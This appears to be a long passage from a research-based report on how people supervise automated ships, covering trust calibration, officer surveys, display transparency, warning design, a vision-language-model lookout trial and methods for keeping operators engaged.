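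That last piece of advice would be hard for any officer to follow, and it depends on how often she objects to sound plans. If her specificity were 95% instead of 80%, she would object to about 48 sound plans instead of 190. The probability that a plan she thought was wrong really was wrong would rise to 46%, and she would be right to intervene. When automation is usually right, learning to recognise a sound but unfamiliar manoeuvre can therefore be as valuable as learning to spot a bad one.

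The formula assumes that the officer must choose now and has only one way to intervene. In practice she can often slow down first, which has little downside, and keep watching before she decides whether to turn. If she has two minutes but takes over after 15 seconds, she misses information she could have used. Waiting also has drawbacks, because late manoeuvres are usually sharper and leave other ships less time to respond.

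The officer also may not face the same consequences as her passengers. If her company penalises her for delays, c rises for her while the danger to everyone else stays the same, so she will wait for stronger evidence before intervening.

### Trust that fits the situation

An officer usually relies on her sense of how far she can trust the automation rather than calculating p. That trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's reliability in the situation at hand. Over-reliance means leaving the automation to act when the evidence calls for intervention, and under-reliance means overriding it, or refusing to use it, when it would have done better.

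An officer's trust can match the automation's average reliability and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that four out of five alerts come in clear weather, when 1% of the automation's plans are wrong, and the rest come in rain with small boats about, when 20% of plans are wrong. About 5% are wrong overall. An officer who goes by that average and intervenes only above the 9% threshold for busy traffic will never take over, which is right in clear weather but a mistake in the rain. A colleague who, after a bad fright in the rain, expects one plan in five to fail will take over in clear weather too, where 99 of every 100 interventions will be unnecessary. Both officers need to know when the automation tends to fail, because telling them to trust it more or less overall would only exchange one mistake for the other.

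Examples of over-reliance on automation are easy to find at sea. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept following a false position despite a day and a half of cues that it was wrong. *Automation and situational awareness*, an article on autonomous operation, cites a study in which more than half the participants showed trust in the autopilot despite acknowledging cues such as a change in the vessel's position and the off-track alarm.

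Aalberg found a milder form of it during nine days aboard highly automated car ferries on three Norwegian routes. The ferries' "auto-crossing" system steers along a fixed route and adjusts the speed, but it can't warn of a collision or avoid one, so an officer has to keep a full lookout. Crews trusted the system a great deal and sometimes relied on it too much. Their trust grew gradually as they saw it perform well, and they judged it by whether it did what they would have done. This is a sensible test of its steering but a weak test of how it copes with rare problems, because an officer can see hundreds of crossings in which no such problem occurs.

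Some crews had also found an unofficial use for the system. Near the dock, it sounds an alarm for the officer to take over, and if nobody does, it stops the ferry and holds it in place. The safety procedures told officers to take control at any alarm, but in fog, crews sometimes deliberately ignored the alarm, let the ferry stop, and used the pause to look around before docking. A researcher scoring them against the procedures would record a missed intervention. Aalberg leaves open whether this was a skilful adaptation or a drift into unsafe habits. The answer probably depends on whether the crews knew how well the emergency stop would hold the ferry in wind and current.

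It is harder to show that under-reliance has caused an accident. Aalberg illustrates the danger of too little trust with the cargo ship *NCL Salten*, which ran aground outside Trondheim in May 2025. According to the police, the alarm that checks whether the officer on watch is alert had not been activated. Aalberg adds that nobody knows why it was off, so the case shows what can happen without a safety system but is not evidence that distrust was to blame.

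Asking officers how much they trust a system does not reveal whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's reliability. Madsen and colleagues had their seven participants rate the mock-up on a line from very bad to very good, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100%. The average rating was 58% for trustworthiness and 44% for how comfortable participants would feel relying on it for critical decisions, where individual answers ranged from 16% to 75%. Two participants said that none of its suggestions had been misleading, although half were inferior. A rating of 58% doesn't mean that a participant expected 58% of the plans to be sound. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask how many of the next ten plans would need an intervention, separately for simple and busy traffic.

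### What 1,009 officers wrote

The largest body of evidence on seafarers' trust comes from a 2023 survey of nearly 7,000 people on Norwegian ships. Aalberg's slides report average agreement on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The 2,016 bridge officers averaged 4.08 for statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Seafarers in general averaged 2.19 for statements that self-driving vessels and more automation would make seafaring safer. The gap is wide, though only approximate because the two groups differ. Many seafarers seem to trust the automation they already use but doubt that more of it would make seafaring safer.

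The survey also invited bridge officers to write about safety and autonomy in their own words, and 1,009 captains and mates did. They were a subsample of the 2,016, according to Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026). Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, a professor at NTNU, analysed the answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together, and identified 12 topics. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) lists them with examples.

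Several of the officers' concerns were about the power to intervene, such as having people supervise the automation, being able to take manual control, and keeping a human presence. Others were about the technology, including its reliability, backup systems, ease of use, and ability to cope with bad weather. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in four-metre waves if it failed to take the "bad weather route" that crews use. Officers also asked who would do the maintenance and evacuate the passengers, how a ship would handle a total loss of power, and whether companies would use automation as an excuse to cut crews. They wanted companies to introduce automation gradually, with people aboard during a long trial period.

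Many officers worried most about losing their own skills and becoming mentally lazy, which surprised Aalberg. One wrote that crews were already becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. These officers were worried about over-reliance, even though they are assumed to distrust the technology.

The answers, most of them constructive, identify problems that designers should investigate, but they are less useful for measuring how widespread distrust is. About half of the 2,016 officers gave no answer that was included in the analysis, and those who did may have felt more strongly than the rest. An open question about safety also invites people to list dangers. *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels* (2026), a news report on the survey, notes that the survey measured attitudes, not outcomes, and that officers in other countries may have different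 views.

Stated distrust is an even weaker guide to what an officer will do when an alert sounds. She may doubt that autonomous ships are safe and still accept the plan on the screen because she is busy or because earlier plans were fine. In the survey, people on domestic ferries were among those who trusted increased autonomy least, yet Aalberg found crews on the automated car ferries who relied on their system too much. The two groups were not necessarily the same people, and auto-crossing is a much simpler system than a self-driving ship. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that sceptical officers will be vigilant.

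Researchers could test the connection directly. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?* describes a survey of a Norwegian chemical shipping company. Each questionnaire had a code for the vessel, so the researchers could compare the crew's answers with later safety outcomes without learning the ship's name. A ferry company could use similar codes to match officers' trust ratings with the automation's logs, and have experts judge a sample of the alerts, including those after which nobody intervened.

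## Displays, explanations and warnings

An officer's trust is more likely to match the automation's reliability if she can see what the automation is doing. Transparency is the extent to which the interface shows what the automation has detected, what it will do next and why. It can help an officer who is already looking at the screen, but one who is reading a message first needs a cue, such as a sound or a vibration, to make her look up. Evidence that a display helps alert operators therefore doesn't establish that it restores lost attention.

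### Five layers on one crossing

Suppose the ferry's officer comes to the controls at minute two, when the automation has just detected the cargo ship. Her display could show five layers of information:

| Layer | What the display shows | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A cargo ship 1.5 miles away on the starboard bow, heading north at 11 knots, with a collision in five and a half minutes | Whether the radar, the camera and the view from the window agree |
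| Classification under the collision regulations | The ship is crossing from starboard, so the ferry gives way | Whether this is the right rule |
| Planned manoeuvre | Turn to starboard at minute three, pass behind the ship, turn back at minute seven | Whether there is room, and when the ferry will next change course |
| Rejected alternatives | Turning to port would cross ahead of the ship; slowing to 6 knots would clear it by 0.4 miles but add two minutes | Whether she would choose differently |
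| Certainty | High for the ship's position, lower for its future course because it may turn towards a harbour | What she should keep watching |

The classification layer might have helped the Storfjorden officers who misread which ships the dotted line would pass behind. An officer who could see the rejected alternatives and preferred to slow down could select that option without taking over the steering.

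Many researchers group this information by the levels of the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Xu describes level 2 as covering the automation's reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 as covering its predictions, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. On the ferry's display, the classification and the rejected alternatives belong to level 2, and the certainty to level 3.

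In the harder version of the crossing, everything on this display could be correct while the ferry heads for the sailing boat. The officer would see the right rule, a sensible turn and high certainty about the cargo ship. Only the detection layer could reveal the mistake, and only if it showed echoes that the software had filtered out, perhaps as grey dots marked "probably waves". On a windy day there might be hundreds of these dots, and an officer who sees too many will stop looking at them, so designers have to decide how many to show.

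### The navigator experiments

For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe developed and tested a layered display for collision avoidance. He and his colleagues first reviewed 17 articles on transparency, then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use to avoid collisions. To decide what each layer should contain, they adapted a model of how people process information. They worked on the design in workshops with five navigators.

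The final experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), tested how transparency and the complexity of the situation affected 34 navigators as they interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the thesis, the experiment found effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

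The sample of 34 navigators is large for this field, nearly five times the size of the one in the Storfjorden experiment. The workload result is also evidence against the concern that extra layers will overwhelm people. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so they already had a reason to pay attention to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about operators who are already alert, but it did not test whether the same display would draw the attention of someone who had been watching an empty fjord for three hours.

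### Do explanations take too long to read?

Low workload doesn't mean an explanation is quick to read, because an officer can spend an extra 20 seconds reading without finding it demanding. At about 240 words a minute, a 45-word explanation takes 11 seconds to read. In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, the operator at the desk had 25 seconds to spare. If the explanation saves her 20 seconds of searching the chart, she gains nine seconds. If she reads it and then checks every ship anyway, she loses 11 seconds, although the check may be worth the time.

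An explanation therefore saves the operator time only if it replaces some of her searching. A label beside the cargo ship can do this better than a paragraph at the edge of the screen, because she can read it while looking at the ship.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

A good explanation may also make a bad plan more convincing. Take the officer from the earlier example, who has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and deals with 1,000 alerts, 50 of which need an intervention. Suppose explanations help her recognise sound plans, so her specificity rises to 95%, but also make her less suspicious, so her sensitivity falls to 70%:

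| | Needed interventions missed | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 10 | 190 |
| With explanations | 15 | 48 |

Her accuracy rises from 80% to about 94%, and she may well feel she understands the system better, but she misses five more dangerous plans. The explanations also prevent 142 unnecessary interventions. If all five of the additional missed plans lead to accidents, the explanations reduce accidents overall only if more than about one in 28 of those interventions would have caused one.

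These numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the concern behind them. Madsen and colleagues noticed more passive decision-making when they added information to their display. In laboratory research outside shipping, operators who received extra but ambiguous information decided faster and performed worse, which suggests complacency. The kind of explanation may matter too. Daronnat (2022), also working outside shipping, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. On the ferry, a descriptive explanation might be "cargo ship will pass 0.1 miles ahead", and a prescriptive one might be "turn to starboard". This fits the finding by Onnasch and colleagues that operators recover worse once automation selects actions for them.

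To test for over-reliance, researchers have to include wrong plans with plausible explanations. If the automation is always right, the experiment can only show that explanations make people agree with it more often.

### Warnings that build up in stages

Inland vessels often have a track-keeping system that steers along a set path but ignores obstacles and the edges of the fairway. Hornig and colleagues designed a warning system for these vessels. The "three stages" in their title are steps in a calculation:

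1. The system predicts where the vessel will be when the shipmaster is ready to act. It allows 40 seconds for reaching the controls, assessing the situation and planning, plus ten seconds for delays in its own updates and calculations. In their simulation, a 105-metre vessel moving at 2.5 metres per second covers 125 metres in that time.
2. From that position, it calculates the best path that the vessel can follow using the rudder alone.
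3. It checks how close that path comes to obstacles and the fairway boundary, and sets the warning level.

The warning has three levels. Green means the vessel can stay close to its planned path with enough room on all sides. Yellow means the vessel will have to leave its path to avoid something, or something will come inside an area 2.5 times the vessel's length and width. The shipmaster should then get ready to intervene. Red means that even on the best path something will come inside an area twice the vessel's length and width, and the shipmaster should take control immediately.

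If the shipmaster needs the full 50 seconds, the red warning therefore comes too late for him to keep the smaller area clear by steering. He may still avoid a collision by braking, which the calculation deliberately leaves out, or by acting sooner. The yellow warning has to bring him to the controls, but a vessel drifting towards the bank could go from yellow to red quickly because the two areas differ by only 2.4 metres on each side of the hull.

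Hornig and colleagues tested the system in computer simulations of three dangerous scenarios, without human operators. Nobody yet knows whether shipmasters would respond to the yellow warning or wait for the red one. The 40 seconds would be too short for the masters in Wróbel's survey, who estimated they needed 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency.

Staging could still help an on-call officer who is slow to respond. In the earlier calculation, the automation had to alert her about nine times a day. It could instead send a quiet notice when another ship is 4.5 miles away and sound an urgent alarm at 0.8 miles. The alarm would sound fewer than two times a day, but she would still have to go to the bridge for all nine notices, and about four in five would end without an alarm. If she learns to stay in her cabin until the alarm sounds, she will arrive too late.

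### Getting a distracted person to look up

In a driving study by Shu Ma and others, drivers who were doing something else had better situation awareness, less physiological stress and better takeovers with two-stage warnings than with single-stage ones. Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) adapted the form of the warning to what the driver was doing. The adapted warnings led to safer takeovers and better situation awareness than spoken warnings that were the same for every activity, and they demanded less attention.

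These results support the idea that a warning should suit the person who has to notice it. An officer on the telephone might miss a spoken warning but feel a vibrating wristband. The benefit may be much larger or smaller on a ship, though.

There is less maritime evidence. On-screen warnings made a large difference in the Trondheim experiment, but the participants were told to keep watching the screens. Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive interface that would estimate the operator's state as she works and adjust what it explains and when. It could, for example, use a louder signal and a shorter message when she seems drowsy, but it might also misclassify a tired operator as attentive and do nothing.

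A colour-coded system would stay green for the sailing boat mistaken for waves, and this could reassure an officer who would otherwise look out of the window.

### Porathe's alarm screen

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) begins with the near-grounding of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* on 23 March 2019. That morning, the ship's sensors registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds of the engine crew acknowledging it. In the afternoon, during a storm off the Norwegian coast, the diesel generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. It came within about a ship's length of running aground. The crew restored power after about half an hour.

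Porathe, writing before the final accident report, suspects the crew did not realise the alarms could lead to a sudden shutdown. He would have given them a button to defer it, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away. The generators might have failed before then, but the crew could have weighed the risk of damaging them against the danger of drifting ashore in a storm.

For remote operators, he proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display that appears with the alarm and shows only what the operator needs to understand it:

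- An icon shows the kind of problem, such as a ship on the port bow that should give way, from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it.
- A coloured border shows whether the operator has to act. Orange means that the automation can handle the situation without her.
- A shrinking pie chart shows how much time is left before the automation carries out its own manoeuvre.
- A weather symbol covers conditions such as darkness, wind, current and visibility, which can change the collision rules that apply.
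- A short text or picture gives the automation's analysis, its plan and the alternatives, and the operator can choose another manoeuvre with one click.

She can also correct the automation's assumptions about another ship. If that ship's captain radios that he will turn to port, she clicks on that route, and the automation plans accordingly. She supplies information the sensors could not detect, without having to steer.

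The countdown shows an officer who has just arrived how long she has, which the five layers do not. She needs to know this before she can decide how much to read. If it shows ten seconds, she might look only at the planned manoeuvre. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator, so it must have a manoeuvre ready in case the time runs out and she has done nothing.

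Porathe would also give the automation the operator's expected response time. A company would schedule each operator for periods at different "operator readiness levels", mixing quiet ocean passages with port approaches, and the automation would adjust its behaviour to the response time for each level. To take manual control, the operator would press a button on top of a joystick. But Porathe thinks it would usually be safer for remote operators to set a heading and speed or drag points on a route, because they may have lost their ship-handling skills.

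All of this is a proposal, and Porathe reports no tests with operators. He acknowledges its main weakness, that the automation can choose the right icon only if it has interpreted the situation correctly.

### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator takes over

Porathe's countdown needs an automatic manoeuvre that is safe enough to carry out if nobody responds. *Foundation models on the bridge*, the December 2025 study whose sea trial involved a diver flag, tests one way of choosing that manoeuvre. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, so it may treat the flag as a small floating object without recognising that people could be underwater nearby. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may recognise what the flag means.

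The Semantic Lookout system starts when an alert comes in. It identifies the water in one camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water. The model receives the image with the paths numbered and picks one, or picks zero to hold position. It also writes up to 15 words each on what the image shows, why that matters and what to do. The vessel then follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model's answer is late or unusable, the vessel holds position.

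The researchers first tried several models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They added the fires and signs with image-editing software. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with descriptions written by people. A version of GPT-5 had the best average, 0.87, but took 30 seconds to answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. The models did much worse on diver flags, where the best average was 0.62. Some answers recommended slowing down and keeping clear without identifying the hazard, which could easily convince a hurried operator that the system had understood the scene.

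Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and the researchers counted a path as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it. They compared the model that chose best, using a majority of three attempts, with simple rules:

| How the path was chosen | Acceptable | Among the raters' best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of three attempts | 68% | 48% |
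| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either rule, but with 40 scenes the 95% confidence intervals for acceptable choices overlap. It also chose an unacceptable path about a third of the time. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, its choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping the same course took it 4.3 metres closer. In the worst scene for the model, the vessel ended up 0.9 metres closer to the fire.

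The sea trial consisted of five runs with a five-metre research vessel. Every step from the alert to the operator's takeover worked, but the researchers raised each alert by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. In 30 seconds, the ferry travels 185 metres at 12 knots, and the officer loses half of the 60 seconds available to deal with the sailing boat. Newer models may be faster.

In a separate test on a small set of images, an automatic detector flagged all ten artificial anomalies and about 4% of 100 ordinary scenes. If it checked one image every two seconds and treated each as a new case, 4% would mean about 72 false alarms an hour. The real number might be far lower, because consecutive images look much alike and the system could wait for several suspicious ones in a row before raising an alarm. The rate would still have to fall far below 72 an hour before anyone could use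 the detector to call an officer to the bridge.

### What confused the five operators

The people who took control in these five runs came from the researchers' own circle, and three had never driven a boat. They sat beside the control station until the model had chosen a path and the vessel was moving. They knew they would have to take over and bring the vessel to the nearest dock. The trial therefore tested what alert people could understand from the display, not whether the automatic manoeuvre would give a distracted operator enough time.

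All five recognised the problem to some extent and brought the vessel in safely. But several did not know whether the automation was steering or only making a suggestion. The control system may not have made this easier, because it changes from automatic to manual control gradually:

thrust = (1 − α) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

Here α is 0 under automatic control and 1 under manual control. When the operator first moves the joystick, her command counts at half strength and the automation's at full strength. If she keeps pushing, α rises until only her command counts. This avoids a sudden jerk, and she never has to find a switch, but for a short time it is unclear who is steering.

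The layout caused problems too. The camera picture and the model's text were on the upper screen and the map on the lower one, so people who watched the camera missed the vessel's predicted path and the time since the alert. They found the text too long, even though the model could write no more than 45 words. They wanted the hazard, its distance and the vessel's path drawn directly on the camera picture.

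The trial used *Prometheus*, a display prototype from NTNU, to which the researchers had added the map and the model's text. Its designers put the camera view first and aimed to make it clear who has control. Several participants were still unsure who had control, which suggests that a small mode indicator is not enough when someone is in a hurry. The researchers recommend a permanent indicator and an explicit banner whenever control changes. Because the trial had only five participants and one scenario, its findings are useful for improving the prototype but cannot show that the improved version would work.

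### What seafarers think of an AI assistant

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked seafarers and nautical students to judge a "maritime assistant". Participants looked at still images of ships on a collision course and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. One scenario was simple and the other had dense traffic. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

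Participants generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about statements that it was trustworthy. Their trust was almost the same in both scenarios (p = 0.94). That would be worrying if the assistant had been less reliable in dense traffic, but the researchers had made it right every time, so the survey could not show whether people would notice its mistakes. Participants found the assistant easy to understand and seldom changed their minds after seeing it, perhaps only because most had already reached the right answer.

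In their written answers, some participants thought that the assistant would give young officers confidence, help them keep track of the traffic and save time. Others worried about faulty sensors, jammed satellite signals, distraction and more alarms on the bridge. They also feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic on their own. A clearer display cannot solve that last problem, because an officer who has never worked out a crossing herself has no judgment of her own to compare with the assistant's explanation.

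## Keeping the operator active during normal running

A company can help an officer keep her own judgement by giving some of the automation's work back to her during normal running. More automation tends to improve performance in these conditions, so the extra work will usually make performance on ordinary crossings somewhat worse. It is worthwhile only if it makes her noticeably better at the rare intervention.

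| Method | What the operator does | Part of readiness it should protect | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint steering | Keeps a hand on the control and feels the automation's forces | Detection and execution | Ties her to one vessel | She and the automation push against each other |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each manoeuvre before it starts | Understanding and decision | Delay while she reads the plan | She accepts by habit |
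| Scheduled manual control | Takes over completely at set times | Execution, and perhaps detection afterwards | Her own errors and some fuel | More changes of control, and practice only in easy conditions |
| Adaptive automation | Gets more work when she has too little and less when she has too much | Detection | Equipment to judge her state | Work arrives at a bad moment, or control keeps switching |

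### Steering through the same lever

Joint steering is a form of continuous sharing in which a motor in the wheel or lever pushes towards the automation's target setting. Engineers call this haptic shared control.

Kok, Vrijdag and colleagues (2018), in *Haptic assistance to mitigate damaging vertical accelerations of small ships*, tried it on the throttle of a simulated naval speedboat at Delft University of Technology. Such boats can hit waves hard enough to fracture a crew member's spine, so an experienced helmsman slows down before a bad one. The Delft software estimated the sea state from the boat's rise and fall over the previous 30 seconds. It then looked up the speed at which only about one wave in 1,000 should cause an excessive jolt. Below that speed the lever moved normally, and above it the lever pushed back like a spring:

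F = K × (x − xₐ) if x > xₐ, and otherwise F = 0

Here x is the lever's position, xₐ is its position for the advised speed, and K is the spring's stiffness. The helmsman could always go faster, but had to hold the lever against a force that grew as he pushed it further.

Twenty-four students and staff drove a four-mile course through two-metre head waves, by day and by night, with and without the force. Kok and colleagues excluded two who had ten times the average number of excessive jolts in at least one run. For the other 22, the force reduced reported workload by 20% in daylight and 10% at night, and they moved the lever back and forth less. The force did not significantly change their average speed or, between runs in the same visibility, the number of excessive jolts.

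Sixteen of the 22 participants had fewer jolts with the force by day, and 17 did at night. If the force made no difference, 17 or more would improve only about one time in 120. But a few participants repeatedly overruled the advice and had more jolts than before, which may be why the overall result was not significant. The force may well help only the people who go along with it.

The simulator had no motion, so the lever vibrated to stand in for a jolt. Only two of the 22 participants held a navigation licence. An autopilot kept the boat heading straight into the waves, and participants with sailing experience complained because they would normally have zigzagged to soften the impacts. More importantly, the experiment did not include an automation failure, so it shows that joint control can make a job easier but not that keeping a hand on the lever helps people catch the automation's mistakes.

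*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) did test this, with 24 drivers in a simulator. Their car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, and in every automated run it silently steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, driver and automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. It then gave up control completely, and gradually resumed it after the driver had relaxed for a second.

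With joint steering, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), kept a longer minimum time to collision (by 0.35) and needed less peak force. Conflict over the wheel did not differ measurably between the modes.

The difference in reaction times probably overstates the advantage of joint steering. In that mode, George and colleagues counted a driver as reacting once her force opposed the automation's, whereas in the alternating mode she had to push hard enough to take control. A driver who is only holding the wheel straight may oppose a swerve before she has noticed the motorcyclist. Time to collision is better evidence because it does not have this problem, although the effect is smaller (p = 0.03). Even a driver who has not noticed the motorcyclist could prevent a collision by holding the wheel straight.

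The drivers had been warned that the automation might fail, and every run lasted under two minutes and included a failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose attention has faded. George and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that drivers felt more in control in runs where they reacted later, so a company should not judge an operator's readiness by how in control she feels.

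Joint steering would probably transfer poorly to a ferry supervised from shore. In a car, the driver feels a swerve through the wheel as it begins and can still stop it. The ferry's automation may be planning a turn two minutes from now, which the operator cannot feel through the lever. A slow data link would also delay the forces she does feel, and she could not hold the levers of three ferries at once. The method makes more sense for berthing, when she is already handling one vessel and small control movements matter from second to second.

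### Approving each manoeuvre

A Norwegian car ferry uses control by approval. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed five navigators from two automated ferries and nine designers and researchers. They also observed work on the bridge of one of the ferries, which they call the *Korsvika*. The 140-metre ferry can cross and dock automatically. As it nears the dock, a recorded voice announces that docking is about to start, and the captain presses "AUTO DOCK" to let it continue. If the captain ignores the prompt, the ferry stops and holds position, as did the ferries Aalberg observed.

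The arrangement works because the ferry has a reasonable place to wait. On the fjord crossing, however, an officer who ignored the proposed detour would leave the ferry heading for the cargo ship. A company that wants officers to approve collision-avoidance manoeuvres therefore needs a default that is safe in traffic if the officer doesn't respond, and stopping may not be safe.

Requiring the officer to approve the plan for each crossing should protect her understanding and decision-making, since she has to judge the plan before the ferry carries it out. But if she works a third of the ferry's 40 daily crossings, she would approve about 4,900 plans a year. With the poorer automation from the earlier example, about five of those plans would be dangerous. With the better automation, there would be one dangerous plan every 20 years. She would probably stop reading every plan carefully after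 the first few hundred.

A company could use its own logs to find out how often navigators approve the automation's plans by habit, which the interviews do not show. If an officer accepts a detour around five ships as quickly as a detour around one, she probably isn't checking either. Asking her to choose which side to pass on before she sees the plan would make the habit harder to form. This would add perhaps 20 seconds per plan, so it suits a detour proposed several minutes ahead but not an emergency.

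Of the four methods, approval is the easiest to move ashore, because it needs only a screen and a button and can tolerate a short delay on the data link. It is harder to use well when one operator supervises several vessels. An operator with three ferries will sometimes have two plans waiting, and the fastest way to clear them is to accept both without checking them.

### Taking control at set times

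*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the best evidence that a period of manual work improves attention afterwards. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engines, and they had to notice when that automation failed.

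During the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing failures. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes before giving it back to the automation. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring badly did so. The control groups left the task automated throughout. After the ten minutes, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it cannot show how often someone on an eight-hour shift would need to take manual control again.

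The participants took over the same task that they later had to monitor. A ferry company that schedules manual steering might therefore have its officers practise the wrong task. In the harder version of the fjord crossing, the steering works perfectly but the software mistakes a sailing boat for waves. To copy the experiment, the officer would spend ten minutes identifying radar echoes and camera images herself, with the software's labels hidden, and then compare her answers with the software's. Nobody seems to have tested this on a ferry, but it would be easy to try from shore, and she would not have to steer.

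Manual steering has a higher price. In the earlier example, involvement on every crossing cut the officer's missed failures from 40% to 10%, but was worthwhile only if the automation failed dangerously more than once in 3,000 crossings. Suppose that she instead steers two of her 13 crossings each shift, and that the practice lowers her miss rate on the other 11 from 40% to 30%. With h and f as before, manual control at set times reduces accidents if

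(2/13) × h < f × [(2/13) × 0.30 + (11/13) × 0.10]

If h is one in 10,000, two manual crossings a shift are worthwhile only if the automation fails dangerously more than once in 8,500 crossings. They can therefore be worthwhile with automation almost three times as reliable as before, but only if the benefit carries over to the other 11 crossings. Otherwise, the threshold is still one in 3,000.

The officer can lower h by choosing quiet crossings in daylight, but then she gets no practice in the conditions where she is most likely to have to take over. Each manual crossing also adds two changes of control, and someone may lose track of who is steering. The *Korsvika*'s navigators deal with this by saying aloud who has control. When the mate arrives on the bridge for docking, the captain announces that "Betty", the crew's nickname for the automation, is taking care of it, and the mate confirms.

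An operator ashore who steers a 15-minute crossing manually would be taken away from her other vessels. If she has three ferries, as in the queueing example, two or three requests will come from the other two while she steers. A colleague would have to look after those two ferries, which a company may find harder to arrange than the manual crossing itself.

### Letting the system adjust her share

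Adaptive automation changes the operator's share of the work while she is working. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* says the aim is to keep her workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. On the ferry, the system might give her the echoes to identify on a quiet night and take that task back when three requests arrive at once in fog.

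A system that adjusts the operator's share of the work needs some measure of her state. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared systems that responded to people's performance with systems that responded to their heart rate. Some handed over a whole function and others only part of one. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but one heart-rate version led to far more errors. Lagu also found no strong evidence that the switching settled within 30 minutes.

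Switching can go on indefinitely if the workload limits that trigger it are too close together. Suppose steering adds 30 points to an operator's workload on a scale of 100. The system takes over the steering when her total rises above 65 and gives it back when the total falls below 45. If her other work comes to 40 points, she is at 70 while steering, so the system takes over. That leaves her at 40, so it gives the steering back, and she is at 70 again. To prevent this, the two limits must be at least 30 points apart, which is the workload that steering adds. With the upper limit at 65, the lower one could be no higher than 35. An operator with 36 points of other work would then never get the steering back, even if she were bored.

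Performance is a more direct measure than heart rate, but it is hard to obtain at sea. Parasuraman and colleagues arranged the failures themselves, so they could tell who was monitoring badly by counting how many each person missed. If a ferry fails dangerously once in seven years, the company has too few failures to judge an operator by. It would have to rely on substitutes, such as how quickly she answers routine messages, but she might answer promptly without looking at the traffic.

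A system that adjusts the operator's workload to her state can also add or remove work at the wrong time. If it responds to drowsiness, it would give her work when she is least fit to do it, so it should start with something harmless and never with steering in traffic. If it responds to overload, it would take work away when traffic is busiest, and she might then lose track of the vessel most likely to need her. Until there is a reliable way to measure an operator's state, a fixed schedule looks like the better choice for a shore centre, because the operator would at least know when the next change was coming.

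### Skills that last and skills that fade

Lost attention and lost skill need different remedies. An operator can lose attention within half an hour and regain much of it when an alarm sounds, but skill usually fades over months and an alarm does not restore it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills airline pilots keep. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a full simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering-command display off, the pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well. They were a little rusty but seldom made errors that mattered.

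Navigating without the flight computer was harder, and none of the 16 had practised it recently:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Only one completed the exercise without an error.

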